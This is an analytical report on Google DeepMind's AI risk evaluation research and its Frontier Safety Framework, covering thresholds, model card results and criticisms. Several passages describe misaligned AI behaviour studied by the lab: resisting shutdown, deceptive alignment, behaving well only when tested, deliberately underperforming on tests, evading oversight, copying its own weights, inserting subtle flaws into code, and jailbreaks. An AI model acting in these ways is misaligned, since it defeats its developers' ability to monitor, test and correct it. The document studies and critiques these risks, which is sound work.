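The OpenAI agent's 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which was hard to place in the taxonomy, fits here under cyber-offense.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test both what a model can do and what it tends to do. They called tests of a model's tendencies "alignment evaluations", which would check, for instance, whether the model resists being shut down, seeks power or pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it.

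Tendencies are much harder to test than capabilities. If a model breaks into a well-protected test server, it has some ability to hack. But a model that says it does not object to being shut down may still try to prevent it when it has a real chance. A model that recognises tests could also behave well only during them. The researchers therefore recommended testing in many situations, setting traps that appear to offer a chance to misbehave, and studying the model's internal workings.

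A model may also fail a test for a capability it has, because the testers don't know how to get the best out of it. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance.

Because of these uncertainties, Shevlane and colleagues proposed a cautious rule under which developers would treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Releasing such a model would require very strong protection against misuse and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended.

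Before training a new model, a developer would examine earlier or smaller ones to try to predict how it would perform. The developer would then test the new model at regular intervals during training. Bad enough results would justify delaying or pausing the run, changing the training method or settling for a weaker model. The researchers advised developers against promising customers firm release dates, since that would make it harder to stop.

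Before release, the developer would give outside researchers and auditors access to the model. It would then start with a small release, expand it as evidence of safety accumulated, and remain ready to withdraw the model. Shevlane and colleagues noted that a highly capable model might need testing even before the company used it internally, because a coding assistant could insert subtle flaws into the company's own software. They also wanted test results to inform security measures and reports to regulators.

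The proposal does not specify which results are bad enough to stop training or release. Google DeepMind later tried to fill this large gap with its Critical Capability Levels.

### The older work on misalignment

DeepMind's research on misaligned language models predates both 2023 papers and the taxonomy. In March 2021, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues published *Alignment of Language Agents*, which examined AI systems that act only by producing text. They argued that such systems could cause serious harm, and pointed to deceptive and manipulative language as possible dangers. Most earlier work on alignment had considered systems that act directly in the world, such as robots, perhaps because text seemed unlikely to cause serious harm.

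Kenton and colleagues focused on accidents in which a designer specifies something slightly different from what they want. For example, a designer might want a chatbot to give true answers but train it on ratings from people, who can only reward answers that seem true to them. The researchers thought such problems could get worse as systems became more capable, because a system might exploit the mistake more quickly and leave people less time to step in. They also discussed "deceptive alignment", in which a system behaves as its designers want only as a means to some other goal.

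Four of this paper's six authors also worked on the taxonomy: Zachary Kenton, Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Irving. The two papers cover largely separate parts of the subject. Kenton and colleagues listed several important issues that they would not cover, including malicious use, misplaced trust, worse performance in some dialects, unequal access to the benefits and job losses. All of these appear in the taxonomy nine months later. Weidinger had already helped to write about misalignment before she led the work on social harms.

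The overlap in authorship was smaller in 2023, when Gabriel and Nahema Marchal co-wrote both of that year's papers. Shevlane and colleagues extended the 2021 work mainly by adding a concern with deliberate misuse, a minimum scale of harm and a plan for acting on test results.

### How the two approaches compare

| | Sociotechnical evaluation | Evaluation for extreme risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | The model, its users and the society around it | The model, both alone and with added tools |
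| Evidence required | Benchmarks, experiments with people, and studies of economic and social effects | What the model can do when testers push it, and how it behaves across many situations |
| Main costs | Time, volunteers and access to data on use | Expert testers, strict security, and delays to training or release |

Automated tests are the cheapest way to evaluate a model, but they can still be expensive. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford. Running it once on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on A100 chips for the open ones.

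Experiments with people are harder to repeat for every new model; the manipulation studies of 2026 needed more than 10,000 participants. But tests for dangerous capabilities also take time to develop, and Apollo Research warned in *The Evals Gap* (2024) that companies and policymakers underestimate how much. Some of these tests could also be dangerous, since a dataset for testing whether a model can help with an attack might help someone train a model to do so.

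One objection to the May proposal is that testing only the model misses the context that determines whether harm occurs. Shevlane (2023), in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, accepted that some risks depend too heavily on social, political and economic forces for these tests to catch. The full paper excludes these "structural" risks. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with its definition of extreme risk, which includes a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse, a harm that depends heavily on social forces.

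The reply is that a developer cannot know every context in which people will use a general-purpose model, but can find out whether it has the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe. If a model cannot help build a biological weapon, it matters much less who is using it. This seems right for weapons and hacking, if the tests bring out the model's full abilities and the developer repeats them when the model gains new tools. It is much less persuasive for public discourse, where many individually harmless outputs might together cause a problem.

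The October proposal faces the opposite objection, that researchers can measure effects on society only after it is too late to prevent a catastrophe. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that studies after release come too late to guide development. They described this tension using Collingridge's dilemma, in which early tests can influence a technology more but later tests show its effects more accurately.

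Their answer was to test at every layer both before and after release, using forecasts, comparisons with older technologies and small trials. In their example of dangerous biological information, developers could test whether a model produces it, researchers could measure how hard it is for people to use, and others could model how a resulting hazard might spread, all without releasing the model to the public.

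This answer works well for human interaction but less well for systemic effects. Nobody can check a forecast of an unprecedented disaster against a record of similar events, and a trial in a few hospitals will not reveal a danger that comes from one malicious user among millions. Evaluators probably have to rely mainly on capability tests before release for rare catastrophes, but they can't rely mainly on them for bad medical advice, where the harm depends on what millions of ordinary users believe and do.

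### Attempts to join the two approaches

In April 2024, members of both groups published a joint account of their work, *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that testing for established harms, such as privacy violations, has much in common with testing for emerging ones, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, and they wanted the two research communities to stop working separately. The senior authors were Allan Dafoe, listed last on the May paper, and William Isaac, listed last on the October paper.

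The 2024 report describes how the lab tested its Gemini models. "Development evaluations" helped developers improve a model during training. "Assurance evaluations" used prompts that those developers had not seen, and informed release decisions. Hiding the prompts matters because developers who know the test questions can train a model to pass without making it any safer. Shevlane and colleagues had raised the same worry, comparing it to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

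The testing was less holistic than the report's title suggests. The teams relied mainly on automated benchmarks and concentrated on early signs of harm in the model's outputs, which belong to the capability layer. They also used human testers who adapted their attacks to Gemini's replies, but this method, too, mostly finds faults in the model. The lab had a separate internal council for extreme risks, so oversight was not fully shared even though methods were.

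The 2025 paper took the argument beyond Google DeepMind, with ten authors from seven organisations, including Microsoft and Anthropic. They wanted AI testers to learn from medicine, aviation and car safety. They argued that testers can measure real-world performance without waiting for harm, since drug developers test in stages before approval and regulators keep monitoring afterwards. For instance, a US reporting system helped identify heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for boys and young men aged 12 to 17.

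The comparison with other fields works better for ordinary harms than for extreme ones. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that other fields built their testing systems in response to crises. Vaccine monitoring also depends on detecting injuries in some people so that others can be protected. An AI-assisted pandemic, however, could be a disaster the first time it happened.

The 2025 paper also repeated the complaint about missing context, citing Rauh and colleagues for the claim that less than 6% of evaluations considered human interaction and less than 10% considered broader factors. These look like the October 2023 figures with the two layers swapped, but both shares are small either way.

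Some later work deals with the earlier step of deciding what to measure. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, developed AI tools that help researchers turn vague concepts such as "fairness" into something measurable. Hanna Wallach, one of the 2025 authors, took part.

Weidinger's more recent work includes the 2026 manipulation experiments, which tested a capability from Shevlane and colleagues' list at the human interaction layer. On public policy, the chatbot was not significantly more persuasive when it used more manipulative techniques, a result that tests of the model alone could not have produced.

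## The Frontier Safety Framework and its risk domains, 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024, a year after Shevlane and colleagues had proposed tests for dangerous capabilities without specifying which results should stop a release. The FSF sets thresholds for a few kinds of severe risk and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one. The current version is 3.1, published on 17 April as Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). That September, the company still called it the latest version in the model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a short public summary of how it built and tested the model.

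### How a Critical Capability Level works

A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google DeepMind's analysts first look for a realistic path to such harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats from Gemini 3 Pro, the company drew on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. It described the resulting estimates of harm as highly uncertain because there are few precedents.

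The analysts then work out the minimum abilities a model would need for that path. The CBRN threshold concerns attackers with low to medium resources, and asks whether the model's help would add to expected harm at a severe scale. The company measures this help, or uplift, against a world without generative AI:

U = E(harm | attackers have the model) − E(harm | attackers have no generative AI)

Suppose such attackers have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 50,000 people, or five expected deaths a year. A model that triples their chance raises this to 15, so U is ten deaths a year. The FSF sets no maximum acceptable U and doesn't define "severe" harm by a number of deaths or dollars. Shevlane and colleagues had earlier suggested a rough scale.

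Google DeepMind next runs "early warning evaluations", in which testers give the model tools and computing power that attackers might use. The company sets an alert threshold somewhat below each CCL, because a model could otherwise cross the CCL before the next full assessment. It does not repeat that assessment for every update. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, it relied on the predecessor's results because it found no material increase in the relevant abilities.

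If a model reaches a CCL for misuse, Google DeepMind applies two kinds of safeguard. The first limits misuse of the product by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and checking who the users are. The second protects the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, because a thief could remove any safeguards. For weight security, the company uses a scale of levels from RAND, an American research organisation. The company recommends level "2+" for the misuse thresholds, which is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals but not the most capable states.

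The company then estimates the remaining risk and writes a safety case, an argument that others can assess for why that risk is acceptable. An internal governance body decides whether to release the model. A model that reaches no threshold doesn't need a safety case, and the company treats the model's severe risks as acceptable by default. The system therefore depends heavily on the tests detecting when a model has reached a threshold.

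### Four versions in two years

| Version | Date | Risk domains | Treatment of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI research and development (R&D) | No separate domain |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | CBRN, cyber, AI R&D | A first approach to deceptive alignment |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI R&D | Exploratory thresholds, for illustration |
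| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI R&D and misalignment | A lower threshold with rules for accepting risk |

The autonomy domain in version 1.0 covered models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves, much like "self-proliferation" on Shevlane and colleagues' list. Version 2.0 dropped autonomy as a separate domain. The later security rules still address some of the concern, since they are also meant to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company.

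Version 2.0 also widened the biosecurity domain to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and added deceptive alignment, which Kenton and colleagues had discussed in 2021. The company's approach to deceptive alignment was to look for "instrumental reasoning" good enough to let a model undermine human control. This tests ability, so it doesn't require establishing the model's goals.

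Version 3.0 of the framework added harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind (2025) listed first among the key updates. The threshold applies to models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings. The company calls research on manipulation "nascent" and the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security because it expects manipulation to do harm more slowly than other attacks and thinks society can defend against it.

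Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) attached no rules to its misalignment thresholds for when a risk was acceptable. Version 3.1 changed this by creating Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which mark a risk of significant but not severe harm. There is one for CBRN and one for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches the second if it understands its setting and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control.

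That wording closely follows the first of the two misalignment CCLs in the previous versions. The capability has therefore moved down from "critical" to "tracked", but the company now has more obligations. It must assess the remaining risk periodically, and must find it acceptable before releasing such a model or using it internally for high-risk work, though it does not have to write a safety case.

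The second of the old misalignment thresholds concerned models that might undermine control even while people monitored their outputs. It has no direct successor. The higher tier in the merged domain consists of two AI R&D thresholds instead:

- acceleration, where AI has substantially sped up progress in AI compared with historical rates
- automation, where AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost

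Google DeepMind gives a reasonable argument for the merger. A model that speeds up AI research could shorten the time available to deal with every other danger, and a misaligned model could do more damage if it were doing the research. But a model could become very good at evading monitoring while remaining a mediocre researcher, and version 3.1 would then have only a "tracked" threshold for it.

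A different problem with the acceleration threshold is that a model reaches it only after progress has already sped up. The company defends using its own experience as evidence by arguing that outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into AI R&D than Google does. That seems right, but it means nearly all of the advance warning has to come from the alert threshold.

Version 3.0 introduced its conditions for accepting a risk with "for example", which left room for others. Version 3.1 drops those words. It also replaces "large scale" internal use of AI R&D models with "high-risk" internal use, such as building security infrastructure. The second change is probably an improvement, since a small team with a dangerous model could do more harm than thousands of employees drafting emails.

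### Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks

In April 2025, between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind released *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper that puts these domains in a wider scheme. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote that AGI could arrive "within the coming years". The 2021 taxonomy had excluded capabilities "several years in the future", so by the lab's own estimate some of the excluded capabilities were now close.

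Shah and colleagues consider only harms large enough to matter to humanity as a whole, and sort them by what goes wrong:

- In misuse, a person tells an AI system to do harm.
- In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend.
- In a mistake, the system does harm without knowing it, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance.
- Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

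The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It argues that ordinary engineering practice, such as testing and gradual release, will deal with most severe mistakes, and that better models will make fewer of them. It leaves out structural risks because these often call for new norms and institutions, and the paper is about technical methods. Misuse and misalignment are different because an adversary, either a person or the model itself, may actively work around a safeguard.

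The FSF follows the same division fairly closely, and version 3.1 refers readers to the paper for safeguards against both misuse and misalignment. The FSF has no domain for mistakes, and it includes structural risks only under AI R&D, as risks that faster progress could worsen.

This helps explain why so much of the older taxonomy is missing from the FSF. A chatbot that gives false medical advice is usually making a mistake, and lost jobs are a structural harm. But the argument about mistakes is weaker for these everyday harms than for disasters. Gradual release works well when somebody notices the failure and fixes it, but a patient who follows bad advice at home may never report it.

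### Where the six older areas went

The table compares the areas of the 2022 taxonomy with version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework and with the testing reported in the Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash model cards of August and September 2026.

| Area in 2022 | Successor in the FSF | Other testing in the Flash model cards |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | None | Content-safety tests, including in several languages |
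| Information hazards | CBRN, for dangerous information; none for private data | No separate result for privacy |
| Misinformation harms | None | No separate result; hallucination is a known limitation |
| Malicious uses | CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation, at severe scale only | Content-safety tests and attempts by specialists to provoke bad behaviour |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Harmful manipulation, in part; none for overreliance | No separate result for overreliance |
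| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | None | A heading on sustainability, without figures |

Even where the FSF has a successor to one of the taxonomy's categories, the successor is narrower. Fraud and state surveillance, both now well documented, count under the FSF only if they fit one of its domains and could do severe harm. The treatment of manipulation has changed more. The taxonomy treated it as something that could happen in conversation without anyone planning it, whereas the FSF defines it as misuse. A companion app that makes lonely users dependent because this happens to increase revenue would fit the FSF's definition poorly.

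Google DeepMind states that Google's other responsibility and safety practices address risks outside the FSF's scope. The Flash model cards describe some of these practices. Automated tests check whether replies break Google's content policies and whether the model refuses harmless requests, and specialists from outside the development team manually try to provoke bad behaviour. The policies listed for Gemini 3 Pro in 2025 cover hate speech, harassment, dangerous and sexual content, child exploitation, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. These policies cover parts of the older taxonomy's discrimination and misinformation areas, but a model could comply with them and still recommend men for better jobs.

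The results are hard to interpret because the cards give only changes from the previous model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the main text safety measure improved by 0.4 percentage points, but the multilingual measure got worse by 5.4, which could mean a rise from 1% to 6.4% or from 20% to 25.4%. Google DeepMind called the change slight, and its reviewers found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, weaker protection for people who don't write in English is close to what Weidinger and colleagues warned about in 2021.

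Child safety is the one area where the cards mention a threshold that a model must meet before launch. For content safety in general, they report performance similar to or better than the previous model's. This partly answers the question raised in the taxonomy of when a model is "safe enough", but if each model only has to be about as safe as the last, small losses could build up over several releases.

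### Results for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached no CCL or TCL but did reach the alert thresholds for CBRN and cyber. In the CBRN tests, some experts obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both attack scenarios. The company still placed the model below the CBRN CCL because average scores were modest and some details emerged only when an expert steered the conversation.

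The need for an expert is a good reason for this judgement, because the threshold concerns attackers with limited resources, and most of them would not have one. That reason is weaker if they can get the same guidance from another model or from instructions online. In 2025 the company found that no Gemini model consistently or completely helped users through the key bottlenecks, as the AI Agent Index records for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests and the threshold have changed since, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the safety margin seems to have shrunk.

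It is also odd that a model could set off the alert for severe CBRN harm while the company ruled out the lower threshold, for significant harm, "with reasonable confidence". The two thresholds may rest on different scenarios, but the card does not explain the discrepancy.

In the other domains, the model had some influence on people's beliefs and behaviour in one-to-one conversations, but not enough to trigger the manipulation alert. It could complete single coding tasks but could not link them into a whole research project. It could recognise when it was being tested, though it could not get around the test's restrictions.

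Google handled the release of Gemini 4 Argon, a more powerful model, differently. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would withhold Argon from the public for the time being and give only restricted access, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On 13 October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach to the model's safety. Restricting access is one of the FSF's safeguards, but a company can also do it as a precaution, so the decision alone does not show that Argon had reached a CCL.

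Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It covers CCLs in every FSF domain, as well as TCLs for CBRN and for "loss of control", a category that combines AI R&D and misalignment. Outside testers took part in all three misuse domains. The CBRN assessment also considers whether the model recognised tests and deliberately did badly in them, which was a concern after the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The safeguards assessment covers cyber and CBRN misuse, including how well the safeguards withstand "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules.

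On AI R&D, the company found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole. It did find that AI was automating some components while people remained involved. The two findings are compatible because the parts that AI does not speed up hold back the rest. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If a fifth of the work becomes ten times faster, the whole process becomes only about 1.22 times as fast. If four fifths of it does, the whole process becomes about 3.6 times as fast. Progress could therefore look unremarkable for a long time and then pick up quickly as AI takes over the last slow steps.

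If the findings are accurate, Argon is below both AI R&D thresholds. The acceleration threshold requires progress to have already sped up substantially, and the automation threshold requires AI that can replace whole teams. The judgement about acceleration is less secure, because the FSF doesn't define a "substantial" speed-up and the company is measuring its own productivity.

### Criticism

The most basic objection is that Google DeepMind writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its model has passed. Weidinger and colleagues had wanted a broad range of people to help decide what is safe enough. Under the FSF, the company involves outside experts "as needed" and only "aims" to tell governments about an unmitigated danger. It argues that the science is young and assessments will "often involve some level of subjective analysis". This is true, but that subjectivity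 is also a reason to want somebody else's judgement, and outsiders can't do much to check a threshold that has no numbers.

Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework covers governance in a single paragraph. It describes the company's structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, without naming the body that approves a release or explaining what happens if its members disagree. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* names an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg, but version 3.1 gives the council no role.

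Google may also have changed who assesses its models' risks. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reported for the Russian technology site iXBT that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would move from DeepMind to Google's public-policy unit in September. If this is right, the move could make them more independent of the people who build the models, but it could also put them under managers whose main job is to maintain good relations with governments. The FSF is too vague about responsibilities for an outsider to tell which is more likely.

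A third criticism concerns rival models. In deciding whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected. This replaces the original comparison, with a world without generative AI, by a much more lenient one:

M = E(harm | rivals' models and this one) − E(harm | rivals' models alone)

Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 1% without generative AI and 3% once any company releases a capable, poorly protected model. A second such model might raise it only to 3.1%. Its developer could truthfully argue that its model added almost no risk, and so could the first developer once the second model was out. Improving the safeguards on just one model would barely lower the risk, although improving them on both would bring it back towards 1%.

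Google DeepMind argues that its precautions protect society only if the whole industry takes similar ones. Withholding a model does achieve little if attackers can use another. The comparison with rival models is also only one of several factors, and the company does not list it among the factors for product safeguards on AI R&D models. But the reasoning gives too much weight to the least careful developer's standards. A better rule might allow the comparison only when the rival model is already widely available and nobody can withdraw it, as with published weights.

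Thresholds are of limited use to the public if test results are published late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite promising at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments. A spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". When the card appeared, an AI governance expert criticised it as meagre, and Fortune reported that Google planned to publish a fuller safety report only once per model family.

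Reporting has improved since then. The Argon report is long, and the model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash explains most of its threshold decisions. But in that card DeepMind again promised the full frontier safety report "shortly", so people could use the model before they could read the evidence that it was safe.
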